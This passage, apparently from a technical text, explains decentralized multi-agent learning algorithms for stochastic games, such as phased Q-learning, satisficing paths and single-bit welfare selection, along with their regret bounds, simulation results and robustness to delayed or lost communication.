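In a stochastic game, even a reward that arrives on time can be misleading, because an action also affects the next state. *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) uses a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. Before each round, both players see a state, good or bad, that indicates whether both cooperated in the previous round. This signal is wrong with probability e.

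The game can have two equilibria in deterministic policies. In one, both players always defect. In the other, they cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one. A short calculation shows that the second is an equilibrium if

(1 − 2e)δ > (T − R)/(T − P),

which is the condition for Grim with the discount factor δ reduced by the errors. With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 1/2.

Suppose e = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and the partner uses the cooperative policy. In the good state, defecting once earns 2 points immediately and cooperating earns 1. With later rounds included, cooperating is worth 6.8 and defecting once is worth 5.2. A player who compares only immediate payoffs will therefore defect and earn less overall.

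### Learning in fixed phases

Arslan and Yüksel's learners deal with this by judging a whole policy, with one action for each state, only after holding it fixed for some time. They divide play into long phases, and in each phase every player does the following:

1. Follow the current policy, but take a random action with a small probability in each round.
2. Use Q-learning to estimate the long-run value of every action in every state.
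3. At the end of the phase, keep the policy if its action in every state is within a small tolerance of the best one.
4. Otherwise, keep it anyway with some fixed probability, or switch to a policy that passes the test in step 3.

Since nobody changes policy during a phase, each player faces a fixed environment, and the usual guarantee for Q-learning applies. The chance of keeping a bad policy in step 4 prevents two players from switching back and forth forever, as the two drivers do. Players observe the state and their own actions and rewards, and don't need to know that other players exist.

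Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for games in which the players can reach an equilibrium from any deterministic policies through a series of best responses by one player at a time. These include all games where all players have identical payoffs. If the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium in any sufficiently late phase with probability as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also grow fast enough, the players settle on one equilibrium with probability 1. The tolerance and the rate of random actions must be small compared with the differences between action values, which the players do not know in advance.

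Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with a state ran the learners alongside an ideal process in which players know their exact best responses. Each row averages 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible starting pairs.

| Rounds per phase | Time at an equilibrium | Same policies as the ideal process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
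| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

Phases of 100 rounds are enough for the learners to spend most of their time at an equilibrium. But even with phases of 10,000 rounds, they often settle on a different equilibrium than the ideal process does, so small estimation errors can affect which one they reach.

The error rate given for these simulations, 0.3, is probably a misprint. At that rate cooperation could not be an equilibrium for any δ below 1, because (1 − 0.6)δ is always less than 1/2. Mutual defection would then be the only equilibrium, and the learners and the ideal process would have agreed almost all the time once the phases were long. The results don't show how often the learners cooperated.

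A second algorithm by Arslan and Yüksel is closer to plain win-stay, lose-shift. In each phase, the player compares the current policy with one randomly chosen alternative and may switch if the alternative is clearly better. This requires two sets of estimates but works in more games, because a player can leave a cycle of best responses by making a smaller improvement. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) also uses phases, but its goal is to find the best joint policy for a team. In an idealised version without estimation errors, the long-run probability that team members choose an optimal policy can be brought as close to 1 as desired by making experiments rare enough.

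Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, let dissatisfied players try policies that are not best responses. Players choose from a finite list of policies that give every action some probability in every state, so they need no separate experiments. During each phase, a player estimates the long-run value of its current policy and the highest value available against the other players. If the difference is within a tolerance in every state, the player keeps its policy. Otherwise, it draws a new one, sometimes by a rule such as taking a small step towards a best response and sometimes at random from the whole list.

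This works in symmetric games with any number of players. In these games, any sufficiently fine list that all players share contains a satisficing path to a near-equilibrium. With long enough phases, the players are near an equilibrium in all sufficiently late phases with probability as close to 1 as desired.

In their simulation, two players move between a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma. Matching actions in the coordination game usually keeps them there, and mutual cooperation in the dilemma usually returns them to the coordination game. Each player has about 10,000 policies, and each phase lasts 50,000 rounds. The share of 250 trials near an equilibrium rose from 6% in the first phase to 36% in the tenth, 73% in the twenty-fifth and 91% in the fiftieth. The standard for "near" is loose, since a player could be earning only a little over 80% of the best available return. The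 50 phases also took 2.5 million rounds, even though the players were taking small steps towards best responses as well as searching at random.

The proofs for all these algorithms require every player's phases to start and end together. If one player changes policy partway through another's phase, the other player's estimates mix results against two different policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues report that exact synchrony seems unnecessary in practice, but they do not prove it. They suggest shared phases may be natural where competitors have an off-season.

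These learners also receive each reward in the round that produced it. Holding a policy would only partly protect them from late rewards, because they estimate the value of each alternative from the occasional rounds in which they take it, and a reward that came one round late would count towards the wrong action. Neither simulation tests the effect of late rewards.

Longer phases can't correct for what a player does not see, either. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in mean-field games, if all players hold policies that try each action some of the time, their estimates settle even when they see only part of the state. But the values they settle on can depend on the player's own current policy, and may have little to do with what the player would actually earn.

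### Selecting the best equilibrium with one bit

Phased learners can settle on mutual defection even when cooperation is also an equilibrium. Kiremitci and colleagues' stochastic-game version of the single-bit algorithm is designed to find the equilibrium with the highest welfare. It adds a best-response test to the random bit, and a policy must pass both tests to count as a success.

Let U be the discounted total that a player's policy earns from the starting state, and U* the most that any policy could earn against the other players. The tolerance τ is the largest shortfall from U* that the player accepts, and C is an upper bound on U. ξ is the small number written as ε in the original algorithm, since ε here is the rate of random actions. In each exploration phase, every player does the following.

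1. Pick a deterministic policy at random, with equal probabilities.
2. Follow it for K rounds, taking a random action with probability ε in each round.
3. Estimate U and U* from the states, actions and rewards of the phase.
4. If U is at least U* − τ, broadcast 1 with probability ξ^(C − U). In all other cases, broadcast 0.
5. If everyone broadcast 1, add one to the counter for the policy just used.

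After a set number of phases, each player commits to the policy with the highest count. Players may use different methods in step 3, such as Q-learning or a model of the game built from the phase's data.

As before, the chance that everyone broadcasts 1 rises with welfare, now the sum of the players' long-run payoffs, but it is zero if anyone fails the best-response test. The counters therefore exclude every combination of policies that is not an equilibrium within the players' tolerances and, among the rest, favour the one with the highest welfare.

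In the prisoner's dilemma with a state, at e = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, only two of the 16 pairs of policies pass the test when τ and ε are close to zero. Starting from the good state, each player in the cooperative pair earns 6.8, and permanent defectors earn 0. With C = 20 and ξ = 0.92, the cooperative pair gets about three times as many endorsements as the defectors. It gets one every 145 phases on average, and around 2,300 phases are enough for both players to commit to it with 99% certainty.

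A player with a higher tolerance gives up more of their own payoff for the group. If both players in this game cooperated in both states, each would earn 10, but either could earn 20 by always defecting. They will therefore accept unconditional cooperation only if their tolerance τ is at least 10. With an unlimited tolerance, everyone passes the best-response test, so the algorithm simply maximizes welfare.

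A partial increase in tolerance doesn't always help. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, a cooperator facing a defector could gain 0.2 by switching, and a player in mutual cooperation could gain 0.3. If τ is between these two numbers, both one-sided defections and mutual defection pass the test. Of the outcomes that pass, the two one-sided ones tie for the highest welfare. Each adds to one player's counter for D and the other's counter for C, while mutual defection adds to both players' counters for D. Both players therefore tend to commit to D, as they would with no tolerance.

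The designer can also measure welfare by the product of the players' payoffs instead of the sum. Players maximize the product if they replace U in the exponent with its logarithm and set C to match. The product is small when any player earns very little, so this favours outcomes that are good for everyone.

In the online version, players can explore in any phase, however late. At the start of each phase, every player broadcasts an extra bit to signal whether they want to explore. If anybody does, everyone explores, and otherwise everyone uses the policy with the highest count so far. In phase k, each of the n players asks to explore with probability c/(nk), or with certainty while that number exceeds 1. The constant c must be large enough for the game, but the players no longer need to know how long the game will last.

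### What the regret bound allows

For both versions, Kiremitci and colleagues bound the expected regret over T rounds by

C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃εT.

The bound is relative to the best equilibrium that the tolerances allow. The first two terms have the same sources as in the original bound. The last term is new and grows in proportion to T. It arises because players test their policies while the others are taking random actions, so the best equilibrium during exploration may not be the best once the random actions stop. Reducing ε shrinks this term, but players then try each alternative less often and need longer phases to estimate U*.

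The original conditions on ties and on the size of ξ still apply, now to the equilibria within the players' tolerances. No policy may lie exactly at the edge of a player's tolerance, and estimation errors must also be rare and small. In the example with 16 pairs of policies, the proof requires that fewer than about one in 900 phases produce a bad estimate. For a game of a trillion rounds, the proof's formula then requires more than 50 million exploration phases, compared with the 2,300 from the direct calculation.

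Kiremitci and colleagues simulated games with three players, three states and three actions per state, so each game had 27³ = 19,683 combinations of policies. They used a discount factor of 0.8 and repeated each experiment 50 times.

| | Maximizing welfare | Selecting an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance τ | Unlimited | 0.001 |
| Random actions ε | 0 | 0.15 |
| Rounds per phase | 200 | 250 |
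| Phases | 1 million | 1 million |

In both experiments, welfare rose quickly at first and then approached the target, whether it was measured as the sum or the product of payoffs. The online version improved more gradually, partly because it explored in only about 620,000 of its million phases. The curves show what the players would earn if they committed at each point, so they leave out the payoffs forgone during up to 250 million rounds of exploration.

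The theory explains little of this success. For three players with rewards between 0 and 1, C₃ is 300, so at ε = 0.15 the bound allows a loss of 45 per round, although total welfare cannot exceed 15. In the welfare experiment with sums, ξ was about 0.79, which meets the condition on ξ only if the best combination beats every other by at least 43 points. Such a gap is implausible because each player's total is at most 50 and many combinations differ by one action in one state.

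Larger games are harder to search. A player with three actions has 27 deterministic policies in a game with three states and 59,049 in a game with ten. Three such players in the ten-state game have about 200 trillion combinations of policies, so random search has little chance of trying the best one. Kiremitci and colleagues suggest restricting players to a smaller family of policies, though it may not include the best ones.

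### Bits that arrive late or not at all

Late bits do no harm during exploration, because the players choose their policies at random regardless of the bits. Kiremitci and colleagues point out that players could store their bits and exchange them all at once when exploration ends. They need only remember which policy they used in each phase. The WSLS player in the opening example fails because each late signal immediately changes the next action.

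Kiremitci and Sayin use the same freedom in repeated games with a single state, on networks where players can reach only their neighbours and links sometimes fail. Each player keeps a table of bits with a row for every player and a column for each of the last m phases. An entry is 1, 0 or blank. The players can't average old and new bits because each bit refers to the actions in one particular phase.

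1. At the end of a phase, add a new column, enter your own bit and drop the oldest column.
2. Exchange tables with every neighbour whose link is working.
3. Combine the tables. Keep an entry if all the tables that have a value for it agree, and leave it blank if they disagree.
4. Save the combined table, and look at all m saved versions of the column that is about to drop out. A version votes yes if it contains only 1s, ignoring blanks, and no if it contains a 0.
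5. If at least half of the votes are yes, add one to the counter for the action played in that phase.

A bit travels one link per exchange, so m should be at least the number of links between the two players who are furthest apart. In any connected network of n players, m = n − 1 is enough, provided no link fails.

Players who follow the voting rule literally can miss a distant player's 0. Suppose five players form a line, m is 5, and only the player at the far end broadcasts 0. The 0 takes four exchanges to reach the first player, whose first three versions of the column contain only 1s. The vote is three to two, so the first player records a false endorsement. Waiting for a complete column would avoid this mistake. The regret proof does not cover false endorsements, because it assumes that a player either receives everyone's bits or records nothing.

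The theorem gives the same kind of regret bound as before, with a term proportional to εT, for networks that form afresh in every phase. Each pair of players has a link with probability p, independently of all other pairs and phases. The chance that a player hears directly from all n − 1 others within m phases is

(1 − (1 − p)^m)^(n − 1).

The number of exploration phases in the theorem grows with the inverse square of this chance. For seven players and p = 0.2, the chance is 9% at m = 5, which makes exploration about 120 times as long as it would be if every bit arrived. At m = 3, the chance is 1.4% and exploration is about 5,500 times as long. These estimates are pessimistic because bits can also travel through other players.

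The simulations use a different kind of network, so they do not test these figures. In each run, seven players had a fixed set of possible links, with the most distant pair three or four links apart. Each link failed at random in a tenth of the phases. Some players could therefore never communicate directly, whereas in the theorem's networks any two players eventually can.

With m = 5, the players did almost as well as those in a fully connected group with reliable links. With m = 3, they learned more slowly and their results varied more, but they still reached the highest welfare. Selecting the best of the game's three equilibria took longer, and the differences between the networks were larger. With both table sizes, the players approached the best equilibrium over a million phases of 250 rounds each. Kiremitci and Sayin expect the cautious merging and the vote to protect against corrupted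 bits as well, but these simulations included only failed links.
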